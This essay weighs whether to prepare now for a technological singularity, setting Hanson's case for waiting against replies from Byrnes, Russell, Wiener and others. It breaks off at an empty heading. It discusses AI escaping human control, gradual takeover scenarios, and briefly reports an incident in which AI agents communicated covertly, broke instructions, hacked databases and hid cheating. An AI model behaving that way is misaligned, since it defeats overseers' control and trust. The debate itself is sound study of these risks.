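# Whether to prepare for a technological singularity now or leave it to later generations

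## What the singularity is and what the argument for waiting claims

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast for people to predict or follow. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and many of them regard it as a danger because such machines might escape human control. Others have long argued that a singularity is possible but that the present generation doesn't need to do anything about it, because it is too far off to work on now and the people alive when it approaches will see it coming and deal with it.

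### Where the idea comes from

In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the ever faster progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching some "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Neither man described how this would happen.

In a short essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the statistician I. J. Good guessed that the hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money, people could then build one with the intelligence of a baby, and with a little more, one with that of the baby Newton. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. "Explosive" development in science would follow, meaning far faster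 than any before.

Good gave the argument its lasting form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out this condition. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early, so he was not arguing for delay.

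The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge named the singularity in 1983 and popularized the term with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt to new problems hardly faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials much faster than people do would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essential feature, and thought it could come from computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain.

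Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument rests less on any one machine than on a long trend. Each generation of technology helps to build the next, so progress speeds up, while most people expect it to continue at its present pace. He tells of a Nobel laureate who dismissed safety worries about self-replicating nanomachines on the ground that nobody would see any for a hundred years. Kurzweil accepted the figure as a measure of the work remaining at the current rate. But he held that the rate doubles every decade, and so he put the wait at 25 calendar years. (A smooth doubling gives nearer 30.)

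### Three meanings of one word

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil described slightly different things, which readers often confuse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, separated their ideas in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong" claim.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
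| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equally smart mind could know what they will do, so nobody can predict what follows | Vinge |
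| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter minds, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Forecasters who extend today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines, are predicting a period that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. They also assume a pace of progress that an intelligence explosion would disrupt. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) counted nine meanings in the literature, found that they fall mainly into the same three groups, and remarked that Vinge's own essay mixes several. Kurzweil also mixes them in his questions and answers on the book, where he combines exponential trends,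 machines that redesign themselves and a comparison with the event horizon of a black hole.

None of the three requires anything to become infinite, though the name suggests it. The philosopher David Chalmers explains where that impression comes from in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that AI systems design computer chips and need two years of their own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed would grow without limit within four years. Physics rules out unlimited speed, so Chalmers reserves the word for Good's process, in which machines design better machines, whether or not anything becomes infinite.

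The dispute over waiting mostly concerns the intelligence explosion, because it could produce systems able to overpower their makers and might leave people only a short time to correct a mistake. Accelerating change makes life harder to keep up with, but by itself it sets no particular year by which a protection must be ready. The strong form of the event horizon idea would undercut preparation at any date, since nobody could foresee what to prepare for.

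Chalmers allowed centuries for AI to reach the human level, but only decades for each of the next two steps, first to AI more intelligent than any human and then to AI far more intelligent. He thought "within years" would also be reasonable for those steps, and noted that some people would say days for the last. A long wait for human-level AI therefore does not imply that people will have a long time once it arrives.

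Recent writers have kept the concept and added detail. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider AI that speeds up research enough to fit a century of technological progress into a few years. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, chip technology, or chip production. An explosion driven by software alone would have the shortest delays, because new software needs only a new round of training, while more chip production requires building factories.

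Four terms recur in all of this.

- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can, including unfamiliar ones.
- *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Chalmers's yardstick is a lead over the cleverest human as large as that human's lead over a mouse.
- *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which may be gradual, over years or decades, or abrupt, over days to months.
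- *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Older texts speak of "Friendly AI" or "safe AGI" for much the same aim.

### The argument for waiting

The argument for waiting is that the singularity is too distant to work on and that people nearer to it will develop countermeasures. A countermeasure is anything that reduces the danger, from a technical method to a law or a treaty.

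Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk who opposes both arguments, stated them early and clearly in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007), which collects objections he kept meeting. Objection 9 is that it is too early to start thinking about Friendly AI. Objection 10 is that progress towards AI will be gradual and that methods "will pop up to deal with it". Sotala answered that researchers take decades to develop a habit of caution and that AI might pass quickly from the human level to far beyond it. He has since marked the page as outdated and keeps it up mostly for its historical value, but the two objections have dated less than its vocabulary.

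Sotala was right to list them separately, because a person can hold either without the other. Someone may think AGI is a century away and still doubt that anyone will be able to control it. Someone else may expect it within ten years and trust engineers to fix each fault as it appears. Objection 10 also relies on gradual progress for methods to appear, so a person who expects an abrupt takeoff cannot use it as it stands.

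The claim about distance has had well-known defenders. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worry about superintelligent machines to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy put such views under the heading "Do nothing". They report that the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore, and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker, had judged AGI remote. Two philosophers went further and criticised the discussion itself. Alfred Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not devote to unlikely futures, and Daniel Dennett called the subject an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats.

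"Too distant to work on" can therefore mean that attention is limited and present troubles deserve it more, which was Nordmann and Dennett's point. It can also mean that nobody can yet tell what work would help, however much attention were available. Evidence that AGI is near would answer the first argument, but it would not by itself show that anyone knows what to do.

Sotala and Yampolskiy list the claim that countermeasures can wait separately, among the reasons for thinking that no action is needed. People who make this claim expect AGI to take a long time to develop, leaving plenty of time to deal with the problem later. The survey adds that later efforts might also work better, because people could adapt them to the machines as they developed. Some people covered in the survey took positions between waiting and acting. The jurist Richard Posner thought dedicated efforts could wait but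 people should gather information meanwhile. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical of the risk overall but still thought more research would be valuable.

The two men drew up a test from this material. They argued that to ignore the risk completely, a person must be confident of at least one of four propositions: that AGI is very remote, that it would pose no major risk, that very little effective work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter. The test covers the claim that AGI is remote, but not the claim that later generations can deal with it. That second claim needs a separate test, because a person could reject all four propositions and still decline to act now, confident that later generations will do the work well enough and in time.

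### What would make waiting safe

The starting point is *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an essay the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote for IEEE Spectrum. He argued that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long people need to prepare and carry out a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work.

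*Warning time* is the time between the first warning signs that most decision-makers accept and the moment when it is too late to act. It may be too late even before the singularity, for instance if people have already handed over powers they cannot take back. *Lead time* is the time needed to turn a decision to act into a working countermeasure. Russell's asteroid comes with decades of undisputed warning, but AI may not.

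For waiting to be safe, four conditions must hold together:

1. There is warning. Signs appear that convince most decision-makers while they can still act.
2. Warning time exceeds lead time.
3. People use the time. They do not spend it on disputes, or on racing one another to build the thing they fear.
4. The work they then do does not suffer much from the lack of earlier work.

These conditions reduce to an inequality. Let *W* be the warning time, *D* the delay before people act on the warning, and *L* the lead time they need if they start without earlier work. Waiting is safe only if *D* + *L* is less than *W*, however many years away the singularity is.

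Suppose, using invented numbers, that it will be too late to act in 60 years, that most decision-makers accept the signs only 5 years before then, and that a countermeasure takes 15 years. Even if people act at once, they start in year 55 and finish in year 70, ten years too late. They would also finish ten years too late if the deadline were 600 years away and the other two numbers stayed the same. Now suppose the deadline is only 20 years away, with 12 years of warning and a countermeasure that takes 8 years. People who wait can start in year 8 and finish in year 16, with four years to spare. In this example the nearer danger is safer to leave until later, but the margin is thin. People would miss the deadline if they argued for five years before acting, or if the countermeasure took 14 years because nobody had done the groundwork.

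A distant date can still help indirectly by giving general science more time to advance, which might shorten the time needed to prepare, and institutions more time to learn to recognise the signs. But a longer wait might equally bring faster computers and a more abrupt takeoff, which would leave less warning. Anyone who relies on a distant date has to say which of these effects will dominate.

If any of these conditions fails, waiting is dangerous. That alone does not show that starting now would be better, because early work helps only if it can shorten the lead time, lengthen the warning or make people readier to act.

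## The case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has made the most careful case for waiting. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and thinks it will then deserve a large effort, but he objects to making that effort early. He gives his reasons in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), an interview with a group that studies the future of AI, and in an essay, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). Other defenders of waiting rely less on economics. The AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun have compared the danger to problems too remote to work on. The psychologist Steven Pinker trusts engineers to add safeguards as they go.

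### Hanson's reasons

Hanson presumes that with most problems, people do best to wait until the problem has taken a substantial form before dealing with it. In his view, anyone who wants to start sooner on AI has to show that it is an exception.

One reason for the presumption is that people will know more later. In 2019 nobody could say how an advanced AI system would work inside, how it would fit into the economy or on what terms firms would buy it. A second reason is that resources can grow. If people invest money now instead of spending it on analysis, it will pay for more analysis later. This reason is stronger when the wait is longer. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, a sum grows about 130-fold in a century but by only 63% in ten years.

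Hanson also thinks that people have usually learned to control a technology by studying particular designs. Engineers of a nuclear plant use its plans to ask what would happen if a pipe burst, a strut broke, or both happened at once. They anticipate many failures that never occur, but they need the plans to do it. Car makers could learn from actual crashes, because each crash was small and local. Hanson grants exceptions, such as a weapon that two countries would both be better off agreeing never to build, but he doubts that many AI problems will be like that.

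Hanson's interviewers suggested that early work could at least build up a field of trained people. He replied by imagining people in the year 1000 being asked to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or invasions of privacy by the police. It would have been absurd, he argued, for them to found a field of nuclear safety. In his view, a field is worth building only when the time it takes to build roughly matches the time until somebody needs it.

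He still thought some people should work on AI risk, because somebody always has to be asking whether the time has come, and they need to know the subject well enough to judge. He thought a dozen might do, or perhaps a hundred, and that it might be worth setting up a system to track progress and raise the alarm. He was more bothered that AI risk took up so much of the attention of the few people who think seriously about the future. He wanted a book on future scenarios, with AI risk as one of its 20 chapters.

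Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview* (2019) is the fullest direct reply. Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agreed that there would be far more to do once people knew what they were building. But he said he could list dozens of problems that researchers were already making progress on and that further progress in AI would not make much easier. Examples include defining exactly what it means for a machine to confine itself to one task or to follow social norms, and deciding what its goal should be if it has an explicit one.

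Byrnes also thought that the time to make some important choices was already passing. Today's research determines what sort of AGI people will build, and some sorts will be harder to control than others. If a dangerous line of research is still decades from success, the world could plausibly agree to drop it. Once working code is on the internet, nobody will be able to get the whole world to agree not to run it. On this view, people who wait will know more but have less influence over the outcome.

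The year-1000 example is persuasive because people then did not know the physics needed to understand a nuclear weapon. It is an argument against early work on AI only if researchers today are similarly ignorant about AGI. They may not have identified the final design, but they can study systems that already reason, write software and act on their own, so the comparison is much weaker than it was in 2019.

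### Why the case depends on lumpiness

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in his early debates, thought that a single AI system might rise suddenly from obscurity to overwhelming power. Hanson accepts that this scenario would justify early work. If AGI arrives all at once, without warning, and nobody can influence it afterwards, people have to prepare beforehand, and since they don't know the date, they have to start now. But he thinks the scenario is unlikely because progress is not "lumpy" enough. Lumpiness is his word for the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps.

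He gives an example in which the average wait for AGI is 200 years. If AGI depends on a single discovery that could come at any moment, the chance of it arriving is the same each year, 1 in 200. The chance of going 20 years without the discovery is then 0.995^20, or about 90.5%, which leaves a chance of about 9.5% that AGI arrives in that time. Hanson agrees that even 0.5% a year is high enough to justify action.

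If AGI instead requires a great many small advances, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Hanson says the wait might then be 10% shorter or longer than expected, or roughly 180 to 220 years. To see how quickly the chance of an early surprise falls as more advances are needed, suppose AGI requires a certain number of discoveries, made one after another. Each has a constant chance of arriving in any year, and together they take 200 years on average.

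| Discoveries needed | Typical spread around 200 years (standard deviation) | Chance of AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 years | 9.5% |
| 2 | 141 years | 1.8% |
| 4 | 100 years | 0.08% |
| 100 | 20 years | practically zero |

With 100 discoveries, the spread is 10% of the average, which matches Hanson's figure. Even having two discoveries instead of one cuts the risk by a factor of five.

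But the table's figures hold only if the average is 200 years. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the remaining work will take only 15 years, the chance of AGI within 20 years is about 10%, even if progress is smooth. Hanson concedes that someone with no idea how close AGI is would have to treat its arrival date as something like random, but he answers that "we can roughly guess that we're not almost there". His case therefore depends both on progress being smooth and on people being able to tell roughly how far they have come.

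Byrnes rejects the second premise because experts disagree about which steps remain and none of them has built an AGI. The philosopher Richard Chappell similarly argues in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026) that reasonable uncertainty must allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. He thinks the stakes are high enough for that chance to justify research now. Someone who is sure of a long, smooth path would put the chance far below 1%, but being that sure requires a lot of knowledge.

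Hanson offers several kinds of evidence that progress is smooth. In every academic field, the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose through many modest improvements. People, firms and nations get most of the value of their tools from a large number of specialised ones, and he expects intelligence to be similar, a collection of many not-quite-general abilities with no simple essence. He allowed that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was something of a jump, but he thought it no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

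Byrnes considers the citation evidence irrelevant. Citations in mathematics follow the same pattern as in other fields, yet mathematics can produce sudden results. Nobody could prove the Poincaré conjecture for about a century, until Grigori Perelman, working alone, announced a proof in 2002. He had built on earlier ideas, but nobody had known whether those ideas led anywhere or how many steps were left. This report covers more direct measurements of the lumpiness of AI progress later, with the question of warning.

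Hanson's own account of human evolution raises a further difficulty. He follows the view that human brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees. In this view, people became somewhat better at watching, copying and talking, which took them past a threshold where knowledge could build up from one generation to the next. Hanson uses this to show that the brain needed no great redesign, but it also shows that small, smooth improvements in ability can have enormous and fairly sudden consequences. His economic forecasts also include a sudden change. Liron Shapira, who debated him in 2024, reports in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* that in Hanson's main scenario, the world economy's doubling time will at some point drop from about 15 years to two months. At that rate, the economy would grow 64-fold in a year. People who had put off preparing until then would have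 very little time to do it.

In the 2022 essay, Hanson asked the many AI risk researchers who reject Yudkowsky's sudden scenario why early efforts are especially valuable if progress is not unusually lumpy. Byrnes had already described a gradual path to disaster, in which AI systems become more powerful over a decade or two and accidents get worse every year. People propose remedies, but these either fail or make the systems less useful, so developers continue with the dangerous designs. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable system will understand people better and solve the problem by itself. Smooth progress would lengthen the warning time in this scenario, but the lead time could still exceed it.

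### The estimate of a century or more

Hanson said in 2019 that human-level AI was probably at least a century away and perhaps several centuries. AI researchers in surveys usually gave 40 or 50 years, but he did not trust that answer. When asked when most people would lose their jobs to machines, which ought to happen at about the same time, researchers gave dates roughly twice as far off. Hanson thought people are overconfident about anything distant and abstract. He thought it was better to ask researchers how far their own specialty had come in the past 20 years, since they would remember the obstacles they had failed to overcome. Extending that rate of progress gave him a century or more. He added that he would be very surprised to meet a broadly experienced researcher who thought AGI was almost here.

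Hanson himself said that, under this method, past experience is a guide only while the field stays in a similar regime, with similar tools, people and incentives. That condition no longer holds. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander notes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a celebrated question about the equations of fluid flow. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Forecasters still disagree widely, but a century or more is no longer a credible central estimate, and it is now easy to find experienced researchers who think AGI may be close.

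Other premises are also out of date. Hanson wrote in 2022 that people had only vague ideas of what a more powerful AI would look like, and that no machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. The second claim is still true if a coup means seizing a government or a firm. But AI agents have begun to misbehave in ways that engineers can examine. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay from 2026, describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents communicated covertly, violated their instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That hardly affects Hanson's argument, because he advised people to wait for concrete systems with concrete faults, and these agents are such systems.

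Hanson also told AI Impacts that he had no objection to research on controlling systems like those of 2019 if they had a good chance of reaching the human level within 20 years. Many researchers now think they have that chance, so a person could accept all of Hanson's economic arguments and still conclude that the work should start now.

Hanson himself had not drawn that conclusion by July 2024. He still told Shapira that AGI could take a hundred years, and, according to Shapira, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%. He judged progress mainly by how fast machines replace people at work. He had studied two decades of automation ratings for about 800 types of American job. The factors that predicted automation had hardly changed, and increases in a job's automation had almost no effect on its wages or employment.

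Jobs may be a poor gauge of danger, however. Nageswaran's *Do humans know when to stop?* (2026) reports an argument that John Burn-Murdoch and Sarah O'Connor made in the *Financial Times* in July 2026. To replace a worker, an AI system has to be reliable nearly all the time across many messy tasks, but to be dangerous, it may need only an even chance of succeeding at the kind of software task that lets it break into other systems. The gap between ability and employability can be wide, so someone who watched only the job figures would notice the danger late. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings in April that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects, only months before the Navier–Stokes result.

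### Mars and the turbojet

Two comparisons have done more than Hanson's economics to spread the idea that it is too early to worry about a singularity. One is Andrew Ng's. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, he likened worrying about dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison suggests that the problem is far off, that people could easily manage it when it came, and that nobody is doing anything to bring it about.

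Stuart Russell criticized the last of these suggestions in the IEEE Spectrum essay that also contains his asteroid example. Companies and governments are spending huge sums to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is moving billions of people to Mars. He wrote that a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe, drink or eat there. His reply applies whenever AGI arrives, because it concerns what people are trying to do. The suggestion that AGI is remote has also become dated since then.

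In April 2023 Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, likened worrying about AI safety to worrying about the safety of turbojet engines in 1920, before anyone had built one. This is Hanson's point about concrete designs, and it is a better argument than Ng's because engineers did make jet engines extremely reliable by building them, running them until they failed and studying the pieces.

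In a question-and-answer piece published in June 2023, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio addressed the objection that working on AI safety now is like working on aircraft safety before the Wright brothers. He said he used to think exactly this way, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind. He had cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from 20 to 100 years down to 5 to 20. Over 100 million people were using such systems, so he thought the world was well past the Wright brothers' stage. He added that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s without knowing what form it would take. Licences, audits and tests of dangerous abilities don't depend on the details of a design either.

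LeCun could answer, as he has long argued, that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different kind of system. If he is right, the turbojet in his comparison still does not exist, and methods for controlling today's models may not work on it. But the comparison now depends on that technical claim, whereas in 1920 anyone could see that there was no engine. It also leaves out a difference in the consequences of failure. A faulty jet engine could bring down one aircraft, and the engineers would survive to improve the next, but people who worry about superintelligence fear an accident that leaves nobody able to learn from it.

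### Dealing with problems as they appear

Some defenders of waiting expect society to adjust to AI as it has adjusted to other technologies, an argument that doesn't depend on the singularity being far off. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make people an endangered species. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studies the social side of technology, made an early version of the argument in their reply that year, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They accused Joy of projecting technology into the future while assuming that society would stay the same. They argued that governments, courts, markets, professions and protest movements redirect a technology as it develops. Genetically modified food, for example, had looked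 unstoppable until the public turned against it.

Brown and Duguid were right that forecasters often forget this. But opposition to genetically modified crops grew over years, while the crops stayed much the same, so we can learn little from their example about a technology that changes faster than public opinion. The example is also no argument for keeping quiet, since societies adjust partly because people like Joy raise objections early.

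Steven Pinker puts the same trust in engineers in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Pinker answers that nobody would build such a machine, because no one designs complex technology to achieve one goal regardless of all other consequences. He notes that even his food processor has a safety guard. In his view, people who warn about AI imagine a powerful technology without obvious safeguards, then announce that it needs safeguards, which its builders would have added anyway.

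This is a good reason to think that developers will want safeguards, though they may not know how to make them. A designer of kitchen appliances knows how to keep fingers away from a blade, but AI developers do not yet have a dependable way to make a system pursue the goals they intend. Some of them once expected the problem to solve itself. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, told the podcast 20VC, "I used to always think that alignment will just fall out," then added that he no longer believed it. The remark appears in the notes to Shapira's *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?* (2026), beside a headline in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says that it is no longer possible to just patch all the bugs.

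In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker stood by his view that most scenarios of AI doom are preposterous, but accepted that AI has real dangers. His longer essay that November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), again separates AI safety from AI doom. One of his arguments is that intelligence is not a single quantity that can rise without limit. He adds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

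Alexander replied that Pinker had doubted further progress at one stage after another. In 2022 they disagreed over whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's failures at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. GPT-4 did such sums easily. In 2023 Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially. His expectation that progress would soon level off has proved wrong. The point about experiments has held up better, since even a brilliant machine would have to wait for laboratory results. That might slow the later stages of an intelligence explosion, but it would slow software research less, because an AI system can run its own experiments on a computer.

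Hanson's default scenario in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* is another version of gradual adaptation. Many firms sell AI systems of similar ability, and people handle most problems as they come up. Competition limits the harm, as it already limits how badly employers and landlords can treat people. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them where passengers are waiting, the firm notices and replaces it. A more powerful AI might escape its owners' control, but managers and generals sometimes do that too, and people can usually deal with it using existing methods. Liability insurance can compensate bystanders.

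Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, objected in a LessWrong discussion of Hanson's essay that competition among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. His example was the European powers, which fought one another constantly but still divided up other continents. Hanson was sceptical that AI systems would form a coalition against people, since people would have built them and put each one to work for a particular owner.

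Kokotajlo answered with an imaginary island, Atlantis, whose people trade with Europeans from 1500 and hire them as craftsmen and servants, but whose religion forbids them to learn how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The change is gradual, and the Europeans start as subordinates on terms the islanders chose, yet few historians would expect the islanders to keep control. The story depends on the newcomers having interests of their own, so it won't persuade a reader who expects AI systems to remain obedient. For everyone else, it shows a weakness in the plan to deal with problems as they appear, because the islanders might not face a problem bad enough to make them act until they had lost the power to do so.

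Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the most complete version of the gradual view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Methods may improve within months, but organisations must change how they work before they benefit much, and that takes decades. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

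If the effects of AI arrive that slowly, people will have time to see problems and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore warn against drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as restricting powerful models to a few companies, which would concentrate power and do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They recommend strengthening society's ability to withstand shocks whose exact form nobody can foresee, which they call resilience. Better computer security, reporting of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers would help. Much of this has to start before the shock, so they want to postpone only the measures that make no sense unless superintelligence is coming.

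In a joint statement in November 2025, they and several *AI 2027* authors agreed that a strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody developed and deployed it in the near future. This narrows the dispute to whether such a system is coming soon.

Alexander thinks superintelligent AI may arrive before the economy has absorbed earlier systems. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he estimates the gap between AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI that is clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four years and a 75% chance of less than ten. He expects AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy. These are one person's guesses. Slow diffusion does protect people from harms that require wide adoption, such as mass unemployment, but not from an intelligence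 explosion in software, which would require only a few AI companies to adopt their own products.

### The cost of a false alarm

Hanson also argues that early warnings can teach people to ignore later ones, which would count against them even if they required no resources. For 50 years enthusiasts have announced that the time has come to colonise space. They have always been wrong, and the public has learned to ignore them, so people may wait too long when the time does come. He fears the same for AI, since people have been saying for 70 years or more that robots are about to arrive. The problem would be easier to avoid, he says, if there were only 100 experts and not 100,000 fans. Computer security experts give measured warnings and have kept their credibility, although he admits that firms often ignore them anyway.

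Pinker worries about a different effect of constant warnings, which he calls the "drumbeat of doom". In *Enlightenment Now* he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looks grim, so people should focus on looking after themselves and those they love. A long rebuttal, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, replies that writers on these risks do think about such effects and often stress reasons for hope. The survey cannot show that warnings cause this attitude, because gloomy people may be more likely to believe in catastrophe.

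In reply to Hanson, Byrnes said that nearly everything he had read in favour of AI safety work included the caveat that nobody knows when AGI will come. A warning that gives no date can't be proved wrong when a particular day passes. But Hanson was talking about what the public hears, which includes the enthusiasts as well as the careful writers.

Events in 2026 partly tested this argument. In March the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described how the alarm of 2023 had faded. More than 30,000 people had signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, but most people then moved on and used AI for everyday tasks such as planning their children's birthday parties. Hanson would have predicted this. Yet by September the same warnings were causing a political controversy, which began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher,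 resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that Coxon's claims were not new, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book about the danger in 2014.

So years of early warnings did not stop the public from listening to later ones. *Prospect* complains that a long history of stories about intelligent machines has made people too ready to believe, which is nearly the opposite of Hanson's complaint. The test is only partial, because heavy press coverage is not yet a countermeasure, and people may well lose interest again if no disaster follows. But anyone who wants to keep quiet now in order to be believed later needs better evidence that silence would help.

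## The case for starting early

People were making the case for starting early soon after machines began to learn. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that even if people could in principle correct a machine, they might do so too late to matter.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought people might react too slowly to control a machine. They can probably understand anything a machine does eventually, but they may need far longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it. In the same way, a driver who sees a wall may hit it before the brakes can stop the car. Wiener thought many of his contemporaries overlooked this problem when they assumed that a machine's makers could always step in and change what it does.

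His evidence came from games. IBM had a checkers program that used its past games to adjust how much weight it gave each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, it could beat its programmer.

Wiener added that the power to stop a machine is useless to people who don't know when to use it. The owner of an automatic bottle factory running at maximum output might go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and almost drowns before his master comes home. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to search the library for the right spell, he might have drowned before he found it. The apprentice can see the water rising, so he has plenty of warning, but he has no countermeasure ready and no time to find one.

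Wiener also described the opposite mismatch, in which science develops so slowly that 50 years of it are like a day in a person's life. No scientist lives long enough to see where the work leads and then correct it, so Wiener wanted scientists to use their full imagination to anticipate the results.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* four months later. He denied that a machine is a genie or has a will, and said that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from rules the programmer laid down (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

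This answers the fear that machines will rebel, but Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing exactly what he told it to do. He gave a careless instruction and noticed too late. Samuel's account of where intentions come from also fits today's AI systems poorly, because they acquire most of their behaviour in training, and no programmer writes down the rules behind it.

Samuel, however, was right about timing for decades. Looking back in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and called them an almost paranoid obsession. In a draft of the same comments, Samuel (1981) admitted that recent progress in computing would have alarmed Wiener even more. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* also says that Wiener's prophecies did not come true.

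Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes I. J. Good as writing in 1970 that it was "not too early" to consider an ultraintelligent machine. Good hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he wanted somebody to start an association for the purpose. No such machine existed by 1980, so people who ignored him suffered no obvious harm.

Wiener asked only that people's understanding of machines advance in step with the machines' performance. By that standard, the work of understanding them can go slowly while machines are weak, but it must go much faster when they improve quickly.

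### Alexander's five premises

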